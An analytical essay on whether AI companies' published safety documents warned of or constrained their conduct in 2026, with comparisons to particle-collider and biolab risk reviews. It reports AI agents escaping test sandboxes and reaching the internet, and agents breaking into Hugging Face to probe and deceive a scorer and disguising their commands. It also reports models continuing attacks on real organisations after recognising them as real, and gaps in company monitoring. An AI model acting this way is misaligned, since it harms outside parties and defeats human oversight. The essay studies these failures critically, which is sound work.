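OpenAI also wrote in the card that, in its tests, GPT-5.6 models could not attack well-defended targets from start to finish on their own. It therefore rated them below "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. By four days after the card's date, OpenAI agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and taken credentials and some private data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that agents can work together and "successfully attack hardened production environments".

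This doesn't prove the rating wrong, because an internal research model, similar in size to Sol, did most of the damage, and the card's rating did not apply to it. Sol agents played a smaller part, though one reproduced another agent's method and ran code on a Hugging Face server. Because OpenAI never planned to release the research model, SB 53 gave the public no right to a report on it.

### What OpenAI had seen before it published

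Some of the danger had already appeared by July 9. Agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store on May 12. By May 26, some had reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed around that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided they did not need to stop the run. On July 4, the agents' activity disabled the software store. OpenAI removed the access the agents had gained and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

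The card opens with the six points that OpenAI lists as most important, and none of them mentions these escapes. That doesn't mean anyone hid them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident were unaware of the message board, and the card's writers may have known even less. A developer can only warn the public about what its staff have noticed, understood and passed on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs.

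METR (2026) gave a more pointed warning on June 26. It wrote that the incidents OpenAI had reported included attempts to make another copy of a model hide evidence of misalignment, and more frequent attempts to get around restrictions. METR worried that further training might teach models to evade monitoring, and said that ordinary pre-release tests could not rule this out.

METR also saw the same reports as "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment, as quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The June 27 alert exposed a weakness in that view, because OpenAI caught the behaviour and let it continue.

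### How the account of the attack changed

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) first described its part in the attack. It said that one of the models was a pre-release model and that the evidence showed agents "hyperfocused" on solving the exercises. On July 28, it clarified that this model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services.

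OpenAI made these corrections the day before the outside investigators began work at its offices. The company was also the first to disclose the message board, in a conference talk on August 5, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The investigators spent six days on site and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they admit were often unreliable. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Those agents had found a way to produce the answers but acted on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would reject any obtained by cheating. This motive is more worrying than the one OpenAI's first account suggested, because the agents were looking for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's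 August account describes similar reasoning.

The two August reports differ on whether the agents managed to falsify records of their work. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but anyone making a safety argument that depends on monitoring needs to establish which records the agents could change. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their assignment.

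OpenAI also set the investigation's scope, which excluded the events in May and the company's own investigation process. The public therefore knows about the early sightings mainly because OpenAI admitted them. The investigators acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

### Failures in Anthropic's tests

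On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which the company's models entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests were meant to run in a closed simulation, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data.

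The failure began with the test set-up, and a model's score on cyber tests does not measure whether the test environment is secure, so higher scores would not have warned anyone. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 includes tests of whether the model can find new software flaws, but the models got into these organisations with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The February risk report did not warn of the failure either, because Anthropic had limited the report to a "small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

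In all four runs against one organisation, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 realised that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Only the newest model, an internal one, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes the open internet connection, but it is a less fair description of Opus 4.7's decision to carry on, which is the kind of behaviour an alignment assessment should help predict.

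The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in a letter that the earliest of these incidents had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. The second objection has some support, since a random check of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including one of the six such runs among 141,006. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. The July count was also incomplete, because Anthropic did not discover the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August.

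Readers had an earlier hint that Anthropic's monitoring might be weaker than it seemed. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7. Three days later, it clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. Until then, its monitoring had evidently left out some of that use.

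### A safeguard that was off while Anthropic rated the risk

From May 2025 to April 2026, a filter for dangerous biological requests did not run on the system that collects contractors' feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had 133 million conversations there, according to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026). A setting meant for internal tests had turned off both the blocking and the records that would have alerted staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious item in the August risk report, though most coverage had led with misalignment.

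Anthropic published its February risk report while the filter was off. It left the contractor system out of the report's scope, so even an expert could not have found the gap by reading the report. In August, according to ai.rud.is, the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". By Anthropic's later judgement, the omission had made the original rating too low.

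There is no sign that the gap led to harm. Anthropic had one of its models scan the stored conversations, and staff checked 62 that it flagged as high-risk, excluding the company's own red-team exercises. They found none in which an attacker got usable help. But checking flagged conversations can't reveal dangerous ones that the scan missed. A random sample would help only a little. If staff read 3,000 conversations chosen at random and found nothing dangerous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 was dangerous, but there could still be as many as 133,000 dangerous conversations.

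Anthropic disclosed the gap about four months after it ended, and no outsider is known to have discovered it first. This is the clearest case of a company correcting itself. It also shows a limit of outside criticism, since critics could not have prompted the correction however closely they read the February report.

### How much can these events prove?

In the same August report, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report covers the period to July 15, but Anthropic published it two weeks after disclosing the three break-ins, too late for the higher rating to warn readers of them.

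The incidents don't refute the February rating either. Suppose, with invented figures, that "very low" means a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe in a year and "low" means one in 100. A year without a catastrophe has a 99.9% chance under the first estimate and 99% under the second, so it barely favours one over the other. Smaller failures are better evidence about the reasons for a rating. Three months of undetected break-ins count against a claim that monitoring would quickly reveal a serious problem, even if the overall risk is low.

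Any comparison of documents with events also depends on which events become public. Hugging Face noticed its attackers, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not, and their cases became known only because Anthropic looked. A developer with no known incidents may have looked less carefully. The August report somewhat reassured thezvi, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

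The warnings in the GPT-5.6 card are easy to pick out in hindsight, but in July they appeared alongside results on gore, mental health, virology and many other subjects. A fair test of the card would also count the dangers it raised that never materialised. Even one of the outside investigators, who works on such risks professionally, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had not seen the attack coming, and most readers of the card could hardly have done better.

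Numerical forecasts are less vulnerable to hindsight, and OpenAI already publishes some for lesser harms. In its card, OpenAI predicts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol will break its harassment policy. But it could not fairly check the forecasts in its previous card, for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed its method.

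## Does publication change what AI companies do?

Publishing a safety document could have made the company that wrote it more careful, even if the document warned nobody. Economists have a theory of how publication disciplines sellers, and the theory's assumptions help explain why publication only partly disciplines AI developers.

### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers how buyers can infer what a silent seller is hiding. Suppose five companies sell AI models that score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on an agreed safety scale. Each company knows its own score and can either prove it to buyers at no cost or keep quiet. Buyers pay more for safer models, and they judge a silent company by the average score of all the silent ones.

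| Round | Companies still silent | Buyers' estimate of a silent company | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Every company except the worst discloses its score even if no law requires it, and buyers can work out the worst company's score because it is the only one that doesn't disclose.

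This works only if buyers can check the proof. If they can't, the company at 20 can claim to be at 100, the others will claim the same, and buyers will go back to guessing 60. Many safety claims can't be checked, because outsiders can seldom repeat a frontier developer's safety tests. Laws against false statements help only when a statement is specific enough to be false.

Buyers must also be willing to pay for the particular kind of safety. A hospital that buys a chatbot cares whether its own patients get wrong answers. It has less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, because mostly other people benefit. Recent figures suggest that price matters a lot to some customers. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different AI models, cheaper open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to Hürriyet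 Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. But Anthropic, which publishes more about safety than most, still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so the figures don't show that customers ignore safety.

Publishing can also be expensive, because rivals learn from it. Suppose each point on the scale is worth $1 million in sales and disclosure costs a company $15 million. The companies at 60, 80 and 100 still disclose. Buyers assume the silent companies average 30, so the company at 40 would gain only $10 million by disclosing. It stays silent, as does the company at 20. Now suppose customers pay for only a quarter of the safety, because the rest benefits other people. Even the company at 100 would then gain only $10 million by disclosing, so all five stay silent.

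Vague statements cause a different problem, because real people are more trusting than the buyers in Milgrom's model. Those buyers assume the worst that a statement allows, so a company at 60 gains nothing by saying that it is "above 20". *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another, who had to guess it. Players tended to hide low numbers, and when they did not show the number, the other player's guess was too high on average.

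Finally, buyers must know that the company has something to disclose. If they can't tell whether a developer skipped a test or hid the result, a developer that expects bad results might prefer not to run the test.

### Three missing cards

Cases from 2025 are the best evidence on voluntary publication because California's law did not yet require a report with each new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, saying the release was experimental. After criticism, it published a card about three weeks later, but several experts complained that the first version left out important safety details.

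xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, also without a card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly, which was unusual, since staff at rival labs rarely attack each other's releases on safety grounds. xAI published a card on August 20. The criticism may not have been the only cause. Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X the day before the release, and at the end of July xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice.

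OpenAI did not give in to the same kind of criticism. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In May, OpenAI began posting some safety scores for its models on a web page, but it did not write a card for GPT-4.1. Critics could not easily rebut OpenAI's reason, because the company decided for itself which models counted as "frontier". California's law now defines the term by the amount of computing power used in training.

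The missing card did not delay the release in any of these cases, and the pressure to publish came from researchers and journalists rather than customers. Google and xAI responded by producing documents. Once a company has produced a document, critics have a harder job, because they have to show that it is inadequate rather than missing.

### How companies copy each other

Developers also respond to what their rivals publish. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies promised governments they would write such frameworks, so it is hard to tell whether later frameworks were a response to rivals or to government pressure.

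Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks recruitment drives much of the copying. When candidates accept a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would explain how publication can affect developers even if customers don't care, since frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

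AI companies have not copied much of the best practice in each other's safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%, but a company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

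Some of these scores are low because nobody yet knows how to do certain kinds of risk analysis for AI. That doesn't explain the largest gap, which was in governance, where the best practices combined scored 75% and the median was 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A company can name a risk officer in one sentence without revealing a trade secret. The companies that didn't either had no such person or saw nothing to gain by mentioning one. In the five-company example, a company would be punished for staying silent in either case.

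The frameworks also contained a lot of vague language. Most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. It is hard to accuse a company of breaking a promise this vague, which helps explain why a company would make one.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change. Outsiders may not notice such changes if a company publishes no log of its revisions. Several companies measured their risk relative to their competitors, so one company's lower standard could give others a reason to lower theirs. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without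 comparable safeguards. The study scored companies' written commitments, so it cannot show whether their conduct was better or worse.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. It removed that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast" would.

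Anthropic is right that if a careful company stops and its rivals don't, less careful developers will build the most advanced models. But the company knew this in 2023, when it already had rivals. A promise to pause is easy to make while the danger is remote, and Anthropic removed its promise as its models were approaching the abilities it covered.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. It states that this does not prove that money caused the change. Competition also intensified and the models became far more capable over the same period, so the valuation is only one of several possible explanations.

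Anthropic has replaced the promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, periodic risk reports, and a requirement that senior executives and the board approve major advances in capability. It also lists safeguards that it thinks the whole industry should adopt but will not commit to adopting alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls this "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change any of it. He adds that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

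Because both versions were published, readers could compare them and complain about the change. Anthropic had to explain itself but did not restore the pledge.

### The costly decisions of 2026

Later in the year, both OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time and probably revenue for safety. These decisions are stronger evidence than new documents, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have given up less.

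| Decision | What set it off | What outsiders could already read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its Mythos models off general sale, February to June | The models' cyber abilities, before stronger safeguards were ready | Little until April |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's first account |
| OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models, September | An agent in training got past an internet filter | OpenAI's reports on earlier escapes |
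| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No system card for the model |
| Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks, November | A higher internal standard; no incident, according to Amodei | METR's reviews and Anthropic's share prospectus |

Published safety documents did not directly cause most of these decisions. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in safety evaluations. OpenAI had not published those results, so outsiders could not have objected to them. The company may have been thinking ahead to publication. If it had released the model, California's law would probably have required it to publish summaries of its risk assessments, and state investigators were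 already reading what it wrote. A company can avoid publishing an embarrassing model card by fixing the model, writing vaguely or, as OpenAI did, not releasing the model.

OpenAI's responses to the Hugging Face attack and to an earlier incident allow a rough comparison of how it acts with and without public knowledge. In July, OpenAI's agents disabled its internal software store, and it resumed its cyber tests three days later, when the public knew of no escape. After the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August. Publicity may have made the difference, but the later incident was also much worse, because the agents had broken into another company. By then, OpenAI also understood far more about what the agents were doing, and attorneys general were demanding answers.

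In that case the most important disclosure came from the victim, Hugging Face. A developer decides how its system card describes a model, but another company can report a break-in without the developer's approval.

Anthropic's delay in November is the hardest to attribute to a single cause. It followed METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, and a lawsuit in which four organisations asked a court to halt new models. Amodei had also been calling for a slower pace since September. He said the delay was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). METR's report could have prompted the decision, but so could the internal data METR had been reading, which Anthropic's managers already had.

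The delay came with changes that cost money. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January and is shifting more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The delay itself is costly because more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic can partly offset that cost by using the idle computing power to serve customers, since it has been renting extra capacity at high prices.

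### A safety case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI said that safety cases should come before frontier training runs. A safety case would then come much earlier than a system card does, and would cover the stage at which OpenAI's own agents had escaped. As of early December, no developer appears to have published a safety case for a frontier training run.

Such a document would be hard to write, because there is no finished model to test. The developer would have to argue from earlier models, forecasts of the new model's capabilities, and the security of the systems used to train it. But outsiders could already have checked some of those claims against the events of the summer. For example, a developer that claimed its agents could not reach the internet would have had to explain what had changed since July.

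OpenAI could also follow its own advice without publishing anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes a similar proposal for legislation that would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to the plan, companies would share the most sensitive material with evaluators or regulators but would not necessarily publish it. In November, Anthropic raised its own standard for starting a training run. Readers know that the company considers this standard higher, but they don't know what evidence would meet it.

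### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 lets readers compare what it wrote for the general public with what it wrote for investors about the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its policy. Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

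Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the successive filings with Anthropic's safety documents. The sequence was as follows:

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Progress has sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | Prospectus | It may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards; no current model exceeds the threshold |
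| November 2 | First amendment | It has failed to notice one in time before; it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The August statement and the November one don't strictly contradict each other. In August, Anthropic described progress up to July 15, while in November it relied on what it expected from future models. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the August report implied a speed-up of 1.97, just under 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

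But "less than a factor of 2" could also have described a speed-up of 1.1. Milgrom's sceptical buyers would have assumed the worst and correctly read the phrase as "almost 2". An ordinary reader had no particular reason to do that, and Anthropic left the more precise figures it had out of the public version.

Legal liability explains some of the later changes well. Courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled this way against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Anthropic warned in its first filing that it might fail to notice an acceleration in time. A week later, it admitted that this had already happened, which is the kind of correction a securities lawyer would ask for.

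The request could also have come from the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose staff review these filings and often ask companies to expand their accounts of risks. The changes alone don't reveal who asked for them. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* cautions that companies also revise filings because of new business developments.

New evidence probably explains more of the second amendment. No securities rule requires a company to conclude that it has met its own safety threshold, and Anthropic could have kept the phrase "may imminently meet" if it still believed that. By November, it had results from newer models and had seen METR's findings. The public part of that evidence was open to dispute. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thought METR's chart of test scores showed progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before, because one jump came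 from an unusually large training run.

Liability and evidence could easily have worked together. The evidence may have changed what Anthropic's managers believed, and the law then gave them a strong reason to put the new belief in writing before they sold shares. The documents of November 9 and 10 help to separate the two influences, because Anthropic can't have learned much about its rate of progress overnight. In the system card, Anthropic assessed one model and promised to publish more on the overall trend soon, whereas in the prospectus it announced that the company as a whole had met the threshold. The scope of a system card explains part of the difference, but Anthropic could have added a sentence about the company.

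The order of announcements also suggests that investors came first. On November 5, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against its policy, ETV Bharat reported. Five days later, that information appeared in a securities filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

A less flattering explanation is that the announcement helped Anthropic attract investors as well as meet its legal duty, since faster research appeals to investors even though it endangers the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. A filing that announced slower progress because of safety would be better evidence that liability makes companies candid even when candour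 hurts their business.

Even under legal liability, Anthropic disclosed its conclusion but very little of its reasoning. Its filing did not identify the future models or give the expected acceleration, and METR's redacted report also left out the forecasts. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Investors could learn that the company had crossed a safety threshold, but were no better able than anyone else to check why.

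Shareholders also can do little with the information except sell their shares. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects the majority of the board. This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster, but also from any who read the risk factors and want it to slow down.

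OpenAI hasn't yet faced the same test, because the public has no prospectus to compare with its system cards. The company filed confidentially for a share offering in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signalled that the offering won't go ahead for now, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think that safety warnings mainly serve the companies that issue them. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and new rules can burden a company's smaller rivals more than the company itself. Hot Air argues that Amodei wants regulation that would depend on auditors and institutions tied to Anthropic, its investors and its founders' friends. The column relies on these connections and cites no case in which an auditor softened a finding. METR, an obvious candidate for such work, had publicly disputed Anthropic's August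 report less than four weeks earlier.

Amodei accepts part of the commercial argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". That strategy works only if safety attracts customers or staff. He also acknowledged that people had accused the company of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

His main reply is that Anthropic has lost business by acting on its principles. In an exchange reproduced by thezvi, he listed examples from the past year. Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology block so many legitimate requests that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by keeping the Mythos models off general sale until June. It also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, including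 those that operate through other countries.

These costs are better evidence of sincerity than any warning, because customers and competitors can see some of them directly. If a company advertised a strict filter for the sake of its reputation but ran a loose one, users would soon notice. The costs are weaker evidence of how much Anthropic sacrificed. Only Anthropic knows how much revenue it lost, and limiting access to Mythos also protected it from blame for criminal use of the model. thezvi thinks the costs were substantial but that circumstances left Anthropic little choice in several of these cases.

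The prospectus also tests the theory that the warnings are marketing. If Anthropic meant them to excite investors, it should have made them most vivid while it was raising $81 billion. About 80 of the 261 pages in an early version described risks, including "existential risks to humanity". But every prospectus lists risks to protect the company from lawsuits. After reading the October filing closely, thezvi concluded that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The warnings may still appeal to recruits and regulators, but Anthropic evidently did not think investors wanted more of them.

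The filing also understated what the company would do. thezvi had read it to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced the six-week delay on its own.

Amodei's list of sacrifices was a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had published a list of actions he thought inconsistent with Anthropic's talk of caution. They included dropping the pause pledge, writing a weaker compliance framework for California, and sending Congress a letter that blamed break-ins by Anthropic's models on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Calvin also criticised a draft bill, shared with Congress, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In his long reply, Amodei defended the changes to the safety policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, but conceded that the company could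 have handled the letter and the bill better. Anthropic had already walked back the letter, and by the end of November Amodei was opposing any broad override of state laws.

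## Does publication discipline AI companies as it disciplines other proposers?

Physicists, a university, a defence ministry and companies that design nuclear reactors have all had to defend risky proposals. The profit motive explains less about how carefully they did so than whether an independent body could refuse permission and whether rival experts could check the evidence. Critics often blame the weaknesses of AI safety documents on money, because the companies that write them also sell the models. If they are right, organisations with nothing to sell should defend risky proposals more carefully than companies do.

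### Two particle colliders

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared the collisions might create a black hole or a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. The physicist Frank Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his comments led to a surge of media inquiries, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Four physicists, including Wilczek, then wrote a safety report.

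Jaffe, Busza and colleagues made two separate arguments about strangelets in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The theoretical argument was that a dangerous strangelet would have to meet four conditions, such as carrying a negative charge, and that each was unlikely. The empirical argument was that cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon over billions of years without destroying it.

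Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, found a serious mistake in how the first version of the report used the Moon's survival to set an upper limit on the risk. That limit depended on assumptions about how strangelets form. Under one set of assumptions, the evidence ruled out only a risk above about 1 in 10,000 over RHIC's ten-year life, yet the report called this "a comfortable margin of error". Kent argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that such limits should be judged by the expected number of deaths. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone means 600,000 expected deaths.

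After Kent's criticism, the authors removed the reassurance and refined the calculation, which lowered the upper limit on the risk to 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. This limit was not an estimate, and they still thought the theoretical argument was conclusive. But they declined to say how much risk would be acceptable, and DeepMind also left that question open in its safety case. Kent calculated that consistency with radiation-safety policy would require a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, a billion times lower than theirs.

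Another group of physicists used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that RHIC had at most a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years. They concluded that it could safely run for 500 million years, but over that time their limit would allow a chance as high as 63%.

Kent could find these mistakes without access to Brookhaven because the arguments and data were public. The authors corrected their paper, but the correction had little visible effect on the laboratory. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek authorisation again. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

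CERN, the European physics laboratory, had a panel study the safety of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2003, and five physicists updated the study in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Part of the argument for collider safety had changed by then, because advances in string theory had undermined Wilczek's 1999 assumption that accelerators of the time could not produce black holes. The five physicists expected any tiny black holes to evaporate before reaching the detector walls. They added that cosmic rays cause more energetic collisions throughout the universe, and that stars survive them.

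According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN had presented its 2003 panel as independent but never claimed this for the 2008 group. Four of the 2008 group's five members worked at CERN. CERN never formally answered one persistent critic, the German scientist Otto Rössler, although physicists elsewhere published rebuttals. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson adds that physicists answered only some of the objections from another critic, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga. No outside safety body had to approve the LHC, and the governments that oversee CERN were also paying for the machine. A US court dismissed a lawsuit over the LHC in September 2008 without ruling on the physics.

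Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a more general objection, using the LHC as their test case. When experts calculate a tiny risk, they are giving the risk on the assumption that their argument is sound. The full risk is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed).

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the 2008 authors, told a conference that the probability of a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose, with invented figures, that his argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal flaw, and that the risk would be one in a million if it did. The full risk is then about 10⁻¹⁰, whether the calculation gave 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Once the calculated risk is that small, a reader learns more from a serious attempt to find a flaw than from a better calculation. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production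 at RHIC* suggested having one team argue for safety and another argue against it.

These physicists had careers and reputations invested in the experiments, even though none of them was selling anything. Brookhaven also had a rival in CERN, which Johnson notes could have benefited from a delay to RHIC.

### A laboratory that had to redo its risk assessment

Boston University wanted to build a laboratory in a densely populated part of Boston to study some of the world's most dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, paid for most of it and was also responsible for assessing its risks. Opponents sued in state and federal courts in 2005 and 2006, and a state judge ruled that Massachusetts had approved the project without adequately considering the release of a contagious pathogen.

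NIH wrote a draft supplementary risk assessment. In November 2007, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises governments on science, found that the draft was not "sound and credible". NIH had not developed adequate worst-case scenarios or given enough information to compare Boston with less crowded sites.

NIH hired a contractor and started again. In 2010, the National Research Council's committee criticised the new study too, objecting that the researchers were using expert opinions in place of missing data to model 13 pathogens, according to Boston University's *NRC Finds Flaws in Draft of NEIDL Risks*. The committee then met NIH's own advisory panel in public at key stages of the drafting, at NIH's request, so that it could object while NIH could still change the text, according to a letter to NIH's director (National Research Council, 2011).

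NIH published the final assessment in July 2012. It was more than 2,700 pages long, so NIH also published a summary for ordinary readers, the *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment Reader's Guide* (2012). NIH approved the assessment in January 2013 after considering public comments (*Supplemental Record of Decision*, 2013). That September, a federal judge ruled that the review was adequate and supported NIH's view that the risks were "extremely low to not reasonably foreseeable", according to testimony published by Boston University.

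The dispute kept the $200 million laboratory closed until early 2012, although builders had finished it in September 2008, according to Boston University's *NIH: Biosafety Lab Risks Negligible*. Even then, researchers could only do lower-risk work, such as tuberculosis research approved for Level 2 on the four-level biosafety scale. For anything more dangerous, Boston University still needed a state certificate and for the lawsuits to end. The city's health commission did not approve Level 4 work, on the most dangerous pathogens, until December 2017.

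The critics got a much better analysis, but NIH still found that the risk was very low and that a suburban or rural site would make little difference. By the time it made that comparison, however, the building had been standing in Boston for almost four years. NIH had already paid for it, so a finding that another site was safer would have been embarrassing.

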